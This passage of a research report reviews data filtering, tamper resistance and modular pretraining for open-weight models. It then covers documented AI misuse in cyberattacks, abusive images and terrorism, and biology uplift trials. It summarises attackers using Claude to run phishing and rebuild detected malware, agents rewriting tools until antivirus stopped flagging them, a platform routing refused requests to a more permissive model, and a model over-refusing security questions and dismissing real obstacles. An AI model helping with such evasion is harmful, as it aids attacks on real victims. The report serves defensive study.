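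Filtering can be more precise than accepting or rejecting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens (words and parts of words) from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was only one 30th. On multiple-choice questions, the token-filtered model did about as well as guessing in medicine but did not get noticeably worse in biology or other subjects.

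Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of much bigger ones. But the 7,000-fold figure measures how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Whether a model can help make a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a large filtered model could be dangerous even if it is far less capable than its unfiltered counterpart.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount used from several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. Training on less material about a subject may therefore not be enough to weaken a model's ability in it. The result is weaker evidence against removing dangerous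 material thoroughly, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

### Training a model to resist change

Many researchers have tried to protect a model after its main training. Some train it further while simulating attempts to modify it, so that it learns to withstand them. Others try to erase dangerous knowledge from the finished model, which they call unlearning. Either method would spare a developer from repeating an expensive training run.

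So far the protection has been weak. Developers of these methods often report that a model can withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test the methods, even the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification and found that current defences of this type largely failed.

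Starting earlier seems to work better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them throughout the main training to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. This kept the model from learning the subject properly.

They then measured how much medical text it took to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At about one billion parameters, a model protected only by filtering needed 0.1 million tokens, while one trained with their method needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For the smallest model they tried, the improvement was only threefold.

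The method hardly reduced general ability, but it did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. On a measure of error in answering questions, the largest model got worse by 0.59 in biology, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. In medicine it got worse by 4.09.

Two million tokens is still very little, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. It is also far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but this doesn't mean the newer method is weaker, because the tests differed. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which it can partly relearn from their general style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of a much narrower subject in larger models. Nobody can yet multiply the 20-fold gain by the earlier result to predict how much further training a large model could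 withstand.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it. A vaccine laboratory may need the same virology that a developer wants to keep from the public. The developer could train one model with the virology and another without it, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, proposes a way to produce both a public model and a restricted one from a single training run. The method adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology modules learn from all of the text, while the shared part of the model learns from only some of it. Most of the specialised knowledge should therefore collect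 in the modules. The developer can then publish the weights without those modules and give the complete model to approved users.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each module can be present or absent, so the model has 16 possible versions. They compared five of these with five models trained separately on filtered data. The modular versions performed about the same as the filtered models, both on the subjects they kept and on the ones they lost, using a fifth of the total computing. General ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

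Modules had an advantage over filtering when the training data was poorly labelled. The researchers removed half the labels, so filtering missed much of the sensitive text. The filtered model then predicted text in the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the modular model did only as well as one that had completed 60%. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb related text even without a label. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this could matter a great deal.

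The 60% figure also shows that a model retains some ability in a subject after the module for it is removed. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science. The results improved in relative terms as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

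Their test of resistance was also fairly mild, retraining the models on about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. In that test, removing a module withstood retraining about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method applied to a finished model lost most of its effect. The researchers expect that more retraining would partly restore the missing knowledge, as it would in a filtered model.

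Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can complete dangerous tasks. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would let the knowledge spread beyond its module.

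### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

All of these methods depend on separating harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. This is at least partly possible in biology, because much of the dangerous material consists of precise facts about particular pathogens and techniques, which appear in a small share of documents. A model trained without those documents can still write software, explain a contract or teach school biology. It is less useful to some people, including researchers who study those pathogens for good reasons.

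Hacking knowledge can't be separated as clearly from ordinary programming knowledge. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how it works. Deleting articles about famous attacks from the training data would not remove this skill, because a model can also learn it from ordinary code and bug reports. Deleting those as well would ruin the model as a programming assistant, which is one of the main reasons people pay for it.

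*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which studies another way of controlling hazardous knowledge, reports this difficulty in practice. For cybersecurity, the method needed an added set of harmless security documents that it had not needed for biology. Without them, the models tended to refuse legitimate questions, because harmless security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind.

OpenAI's study suggests another reason. If gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly and gave up too soon, a model that is better at any long task will probably be better at hacking too. No filter can remove persistence and planning without making the model worse at everything else. This fits Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, where leaving out material on cyberattacks removed only a small part of the model's gain in hacking ability.

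The modular experiment does not contradict this, even though one of its modules covered cybersecurity. The researchers trained that module on academic papers, then removed it and measured how well the model predicted similar papers. A model could do badly on that test and still find flaws in code.

Filtering is therefore most promising against a novice getting expert help with a pathogen, the danger that most worries supporters of limited publication. For cyberattacks, developers of open-weight models have to rely more on delaying releases and on other people's defences.

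### What researchers have not solved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which concern filtering at the scale of a leading model. Researchers do not know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filters, or whether a model can infer dangerous facts from harmless documents. Filters also have to handle many languages, images and video. A developer may discover that a filter has failed only after a long, expensive training run, and then have to start again.

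Replacing dangerous facts with false ones has not worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite biology papers to introduce errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Researchers also have no standard way to test whether a safeguard lasts. A defence that withstands one kind of modification may fail against another, and trying every combination would take too many resources. Some measure resistance in training steps, others in tokens or computing, which makes their results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether developers can create a meaningful barrier to tampering.

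The survey's researchers examined ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found that developers had reported little work on these problems. The documentation for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. No developer mentioned training a model to resist modification, and only OpenAI reported testing what an attacker could do by fine-tuning its model. Companies may do safety work that they do not publish, so these counts are a minimum.

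Thinking Machines has since done its own fine-tuning study. DeepSeek's policy calls for tests without external filters, which are useful but show less than tests that modify the weights. Thinking Machines still describes the removal of dangerous specialist knowledge as an active research question. Private companies also have limited incentives to solve this problem. A developer that filters its data pays for the work and may get a less useful model, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

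## The record of misuse in cyberattacks, abusive images and terrorism

Weak safeguards matter more if many people want to get past them, so the dispute depends partly on how people have already misused AI. Criminals and government spies have used AI in cyberattacks, mostly with closed models, as far as anyone can tell. People who make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults have relied much more on open-weight models. Terrorists have used AI too, but there is less evidence about how much it helped them.

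### Who has used AI in cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the most detailed cases, drawn from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they are probably worse than ordinary misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds a case from May in which criminals prepared to exploit a "zero-day", a flaw the software's maker does not know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a theft that Google's investigators traced later in the year.

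| Attacker | Model | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | Claude (closed) | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Targeted more than 20 organisations; stole mailboxes and drone technology |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Claude (closed) | Looked for exposed passwords and keys, explored victims' systems, copied data | Took over a terabyte from one technology company; reached tens of millions of airline passenger records |
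| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Claude (closed) | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Targeted about 50 organisations; took student and citizen records |
| French-speaking political activist, alone | Claude (closed), through stolen accounts | Wrote attack tools and a search engine for stolen data | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | Unknown | Helped find a zero-day and write the attack code | Google warned the software's maker, possibly before any use |
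| Suspected profit-seeking criminal | Unnamed coding chatbot | Scanned for and collected login credentials | Compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours |

AI mainly saved these attackers labour. The lone activist used it to turn tens of millions of stolen records into a site where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. Its judgement is informed, but nobody has measured how far the same attackers would have got without AI.

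The methods were mostly old, such as phishing, stolen passwords and attacks on software that nobody had updated. The Chinese-speaking group found what may be more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in a month, but Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) that attackers mostly pursue known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

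Attackers have also handed more of their work to AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. A month later, Anthropic described suspected state hackers who had used Claude to run much of an operation autonomously. Critics objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could use to investigate. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting similar arrangements among every class of attacker it had studied. Humans still chose the targets and, in several of the most serious break-ins, directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

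Some of these attacks used published code, although the models were closed. PentAGI is a free program that directs an AI model through the stages of a network attack, and several of the groups in Anthropic's report used it or a similar program. Google found another attacker using a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia, according to Matthews. A ban on publishing weights would not have affected such programs, because they also work with closed models.

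The flaw in the zero-day case let someone who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google inferred that AI had helped because the attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, but has not said which model they did use. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals made mistakes that probably interfered with the attack. AI may therefore have given them a rare skill that they still could not use properly.

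One confirmed use of an open-weight model in cyberattacks dates from 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported the first malware in active operations that queries an AI model while it runs. According to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, the models included Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, and the users included the Russian state group APT28. The malware generated some of its commands as it ran, which makes it harder for security software to recognise. Because the Russian government already had its own hackers, this case is weak evidence of how much open weights help amateurs.

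Cyber misuse is common. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity. Anthropic had banned the accounts over the year to March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These are accounts rather than people or successful attacks, and one attacker may have held several.

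### Why the record contains so few open-weight models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can examine suspicious activity on their own services, and they publish some of what they find. When somebody runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no developer sees the requests. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 operations with closed models and 1,000 with private copies of open-weight models. If the closed models' developers detect and publish 30% of the operations on their services, and nobody detects the use of AI in the open-weight operations, the public record will contain 300 cases, all involving closed models.

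Investigators can still learn about privately run models from a seized computer, malware left on a victim's machine or an attacker's mistake. In November 2026, Google reported finding an unprotected server holding an AI attack system called exploit_agent and data stolen from victims. Companies that host open-weight models may also see some misuse. These sources produce occasional cases, whereas the developer of a closed model can search all the activity records it keeps.

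Developers of closed models also miss a good deal of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so one company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers in regions Anthropic does not serve. The platform's developers had set it up to send a more permissive competitor any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic learned of this partly because the developers were using Claude to write the software. It banned their accounts, but the developers returned within days.

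Some evidence suggests that attackers prefer closed models. Google found that average underground prices for stolen access to AI services more than doubled during 2026, with strong demand for Claude and Gemini, according to SecurityBrief. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried unsuccessfully more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased Claude model. Attackers would have less reason to seek this access if a free downloadable model were just as good. But they may also want a stolen account because its owner pays the bill and appears to be responsible for the attack.

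This preference may already be changing. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026. Only late that month did Z.ai publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which is months behind the best closed models at hacking. The record therefore contains almost no evidence of how criminals use the strongest open-weight models. The companies that compiled most of the record also sell closed models. Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their safeguards. Outsiders cannot check this, and activity that Anthropic failed to detect would not appear in its report.

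### Whether attackers or defenders are gaining

More than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

Because the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed steady, the number they exploit has probably doubled along with the number discovered. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The damage has not necessarily doubled, because one flaw may affect a handful of machines and another may affect millions. Defenders also make many of the new discoveries, and repairing a flaw before anyone attacks it makes everyone safer.

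Software flaws are being fixed more slowly than AI models find them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some reports were presumably recent, and the ledger may not yet show every repair. Still, a model can report flaws much faster than a small team, often of volunteers, can confirm each one, fix it and check that the fix breaks nothing else.

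Even a finished repair can help attackers until users install it, because it shows where the flaw was. The exploit_agent system examined new updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that had not yet installed the updates. GLM-5.3 did something similar with Firefox in a controlled test, so open-weight models can probably carry out this kind of attack.

The period of danger for a particular computer can be written as:

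days exposed = days until its owner installs the update − days until attackers can exploit the flaw

In an example with invented numbers, an owner takes 30 days to install an update and attackers need 10 days to work out an attack, so the computer is exposed for 20 days. If AI lets attackers do it in one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. An owner who installs the update in five days would be exposed for four days to the faster attackers and not at all to the slower ones. Fast updating therefore protects people even when attackers have excellent models, but slow updating has become riskier.

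Security products that recognise known malware face a similar problem. The Russian-speaking spies in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether such products could detect their tools. When a product detected a tool, the agents rewrote the tool until it was no longer detected. Attackers used to need time and skilled work to get around each new detection, and Anthropic thinks that AI has now shifted much of this burden onto defenders.

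Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and the developer of a closed model can give them access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Old software also contains a limited number of serious flaws, so years of AI-assisted repair could make it much safer. At present, though, attackers seem better placed to benefit, because they need only one exploitable flaw and can use it immediately. Open weights help attackers, but they also help underfunded maintainers make repairs. Which effect is larger probably depends on how fast people can write and install fixes, and withholding models does little to speed that up.

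### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

Abusive images are the clearest case of mass misuse by individuals. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. The model could run on an ordinary gaming computer, and its filter for sexual images was separate software that users could turn off. Stability AI removed much of the sexual material from the training data for version 2, which came out that November, but anyone could keep using the original.

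Offenders quickly began using these tools to make child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, examined one dark-web forum for its 2023 report, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*. It found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted there in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 that seemed most likely to be illegal, and judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal under UK law. As the technology improved, offenders also made videos. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

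These figures count only what the IWF found, and most private images never reach it. Better detection may explain part of the rise in videos from 13 to 3,440, but it could hardly explain all of it. Some of the images show real children, including past victims of abuse whose photographs were already circulating. Images of wholly invented children can also do indirect harm, because police may spend time trying to identify and rescue a child who does not exist.

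Casper (2025) writes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that open-weight models are offenders' "tool of choice" for this material because they run offline on a person's own device, where others have little chance to moderate them. He also counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Such models are therefore easy to find, but the count doesn't show how many people use them or for what.

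Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image models added considerably to the risk of sexual images of non-consenting adults. A closed model can cause the same harm if its developer is careless. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Grok's image generator was available only through xAI's own services, including the social network X, so the company was able to restrict it after a public outcry. Nobody could do the same with the copies of Stable Diffusion on private computers.

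The European Union has since banned AI systems for making such images. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. It should work best against companies that sell the apps, because regulators can fine them and app stores can remove their products. Stopping these sales would be worthwhile, since many people who would pay for an app would not set up a model themselves. The ban will do much less to stop someone who already has an image model at home.

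The record on abusive images supports one part of the case for limiting publication, because many more people made them once doing so no longer took skill. This fits Amodei's argument about motive and ability. But far more people want to make sexual images than want to kill strangers, and they can do it alone at home with little fear of being caught. The number of people who make these images is therefore no guide to how many would attempt a massacre if AI made one easier.

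### Terrorism

Terrorists have used AI for practical purposes as well as propaganda. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, concludes that the group has made AI part of its combat operations and daily work. The interviews are valuable because no company's records would contain this information, but they are weaker evidence of how many people the group killed because of AI, since it was already one of the world's deadliest.

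Individual attackers have used chatbots too. On 1 January 2025 a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and injuring seven other people. Police said he had consulted ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him only information that was already public, along with warnings. If that is right, ChatGPT, a closed model, made his research more convenient but added little to what he could have found with a search engine.

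By July 2026, a counterterrorism organisation had counted more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, and had linked them to more than 70 deaths. These figures do not show how many of the people who died would have survived without AI. Police are also more likely to discover a chatbot conversation that preceded an attack than one that led nowhere.

Test results are more alarming than the recorded cases. According to Juelich, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The same counterterrorism organisation ran a pilot benchmark to measure how much help 27 models would give terrorists beyond an ordinary web search, and about a third of the answers gave meaningful help. Both results show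 that safeguards are weak, but not that a real attacker could carry out the plans. All four models in the government's test were closed, so limits on open weights would not have changed its result.

Researchers disagree about how much AI will change terrorism. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Sceptics add that terrorists have usually preferred simple, cheap and reliable weapons to sophisticated ones. That preference is a good reason to doubt that they will suddenly take up complicated biology, but a weaker reason to expect them to ignore downloadable models, which are cheap, easy to adapt and private once set up.

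Conventional attacks may therefore deserve more attention than the debate gives them. Such an attack would kill far fewer people than a successful pandemic weapon, but many more people could carry it out. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take guns and ordinary explosives about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction, and to hire terrorism experts. It warns that one major AI-enabled attack could lead governments to impose hasty regulation.

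*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two imagined scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack. Recording the predictions in advance will make it harder to claim afterwards that the cause was obvious. They are forecasts, so they don't count as evidence of actual harm.

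### Why the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence

The worst cyber cases that Anthropic and Google describe involve spying, extortion and the theft of personal data, with no recorded deaths. No known mass-casualty attack would clearly have been impossible without AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. Concluding from this record that the danger is small could be an example of it.

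Four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a substantial annual risk. If the risk were 20% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. At 5% a year, it would be 81%. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence for the lower figure. It is stronger evidence against very high estimates, since a 50% annual risk would have left only a 6% chance of avoiding one.

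The record is even less informative about the newest open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. If K3 alone created a 20% annual risk of catastrophe, there would be about a 93% chance of no catastrophe in its first four months. The risk could also rise over that time, because a serious attack takes months to prepare and users are still learning what the model can do. The longer record of earlier models cannot make up for this, because those models were much weaker.

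Failed plots and small attacks are better evidence than the absence of a disaster, because there are more of them and they show what attackers are trying to do. But a rise in phishing or data theft is weak evidence of whether anyone could build a biological weapon, which requires laboratory work. Investigators are also least likely to hear about failed attempts that used a downloaded model.

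## How much AI helps a novice towards a biological weapon

Very few people have tried to make a biological weapon, so the record of attacks can't show how much AI helps. Researchers have therefore run experiments with harmless tasks. AI helps novices a great deal with biology questions they can answer at a computer. In the largest laboratory trial, however, it did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the work, though that trial used models from mid-2025.

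### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than without it. To measure it, researchers assign people at random to work either with AI or with only the internet, then give both groups the same task. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them roughly equal in ability at the start, so AI is the likely cause of any large difference in results. The task has to be a harmless stand-in, such as a routine laboratory exercise or a written plan that nobody carries out.

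RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the first such trials, using models available in the summer of 2023. Fifteen small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as RAND's about 64% of the time. But 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

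OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the PhDs' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

### Better written plans

Results from paper-based tests became more worrying in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. The paper cautions that earlier uplift studies were often very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

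In December 2025, AISI reported that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for a virology task, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the AI group's success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.2, a success rate of 54%.

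AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It did not publish the success rates. The heavier users may have been more diligent and would have done better anyway.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Writing a protocol is different from carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine genetic engineering exercise. The study had only ten participants, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

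A company called Active Site ran a much larger trial that summer, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together resembled the work of producing a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

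Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers had expected many more to succeed, and so had the biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Survey forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

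So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

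Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, the AI group had a success rate of 68.8%, against 55.3% for the others, and finished about six days sooner. Participants with AI also got further through almost every stage. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

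Novices working alone might do worse than those in the trial, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But today's models might help novices more than the ones used in the trial did.

### Trials with newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved on a computer. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three. However, the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The sample was also small. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between using AI and going without it, and 47 others did the programming tasks.

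An Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about biology in July 2026. It had 527 people with limited training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and about 140 of them wrote biological plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, and only the radiological plans met the researchers' test for material uplift. The test required a significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who began with the model and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan, so a smaller but real benefit would not have counted.

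Anthropic's tests of its own best models found that they help people who already know some biology. Its June 2026 system card describes a harmless exercise in which teams of biologists and AI specialists used Claude Mythos 5 to work on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with a plant disease specialist did slightly better than those without.

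Anthropic also asked five teams, each with a PhD biologist, to use Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model at most stages and the least with acquisition and production, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much it improved their plans. In a virology exercise, biologists using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made an average of 4.3 critical errors and produced no complete protocol, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

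Anthropic's September 2026 system card says it is difficult to know whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make and use a known biological weapon. The company treats the model as if it could.

### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

A novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology tests, in precise technical terms that a beginner might not know to use. In their trial, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Anthropic saw a similar problem with Mythos 5.1, whose errors included quantities that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these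 errors, while others carried them forward.

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people may learn better by watching than by reading. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though models can sometimes identify a problem from a photograph. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used AI more or uploaded more pictures did better at growing cells.

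The same large gain in knowledge can produce very different results in a laboratory. Suppose that, among 1,000 novices, 200 could find a correct plan without AI, and 50 have the practical skill to carry one out. If AI gives everyone a correct plan, the number with a plan rises fivefold. If all 50 skilled people could already find one, the number who succeed stays at 50. But if practical skill is unrelated to the ability to find a plan, only about ten people would have succeeded without AI, so the number rises fivefold to 50. The effect depends on how many of the skilled people could already find a plan, which tests of knowledge cannot measure.

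A large gain in laboratory success might not increase the danger by as much, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid discovery. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI multiplied success by five, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

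People with some training could be a greater concern than complete novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that a basic university education in biology may help users ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There are fewer such people, but they need less help. Laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

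Trials are also slow compared with AI development. METR (2026), which had a researcher on the Active Site trial, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new leading models appeared while it was running. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release. Developers can't do this once a model's weights are public, so an open-weight model would need its trial before publication.

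### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had far more resources than a lone novice would, including its own laboratories, trained scientists and, by some estimates, as much as $1 billion. It tried repeatedly to spread disease in the early 1990s, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 the cult sprayed bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Later genetic analysis showed that the bacteria were a strain used in animal vaccines, which is almost harmless to people.

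Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study of why the cult's biological programme failed. They stress the importance of tacit knowledge, which the cult's scientists could not get from books. Aum's leaders also chose people for both loyalty and competence, and kept changing their plans.

AI could plausibly have helped with some of this. A good model might have pointed out a failing approach when the scientists had not noticed the failure, and it could have answered questions that they could not safely ask an outside expert. With a downloaded model, they could have done this in private. But the model's answers would have depended on what the scientists told it, and might have wrongly reassured them. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it.

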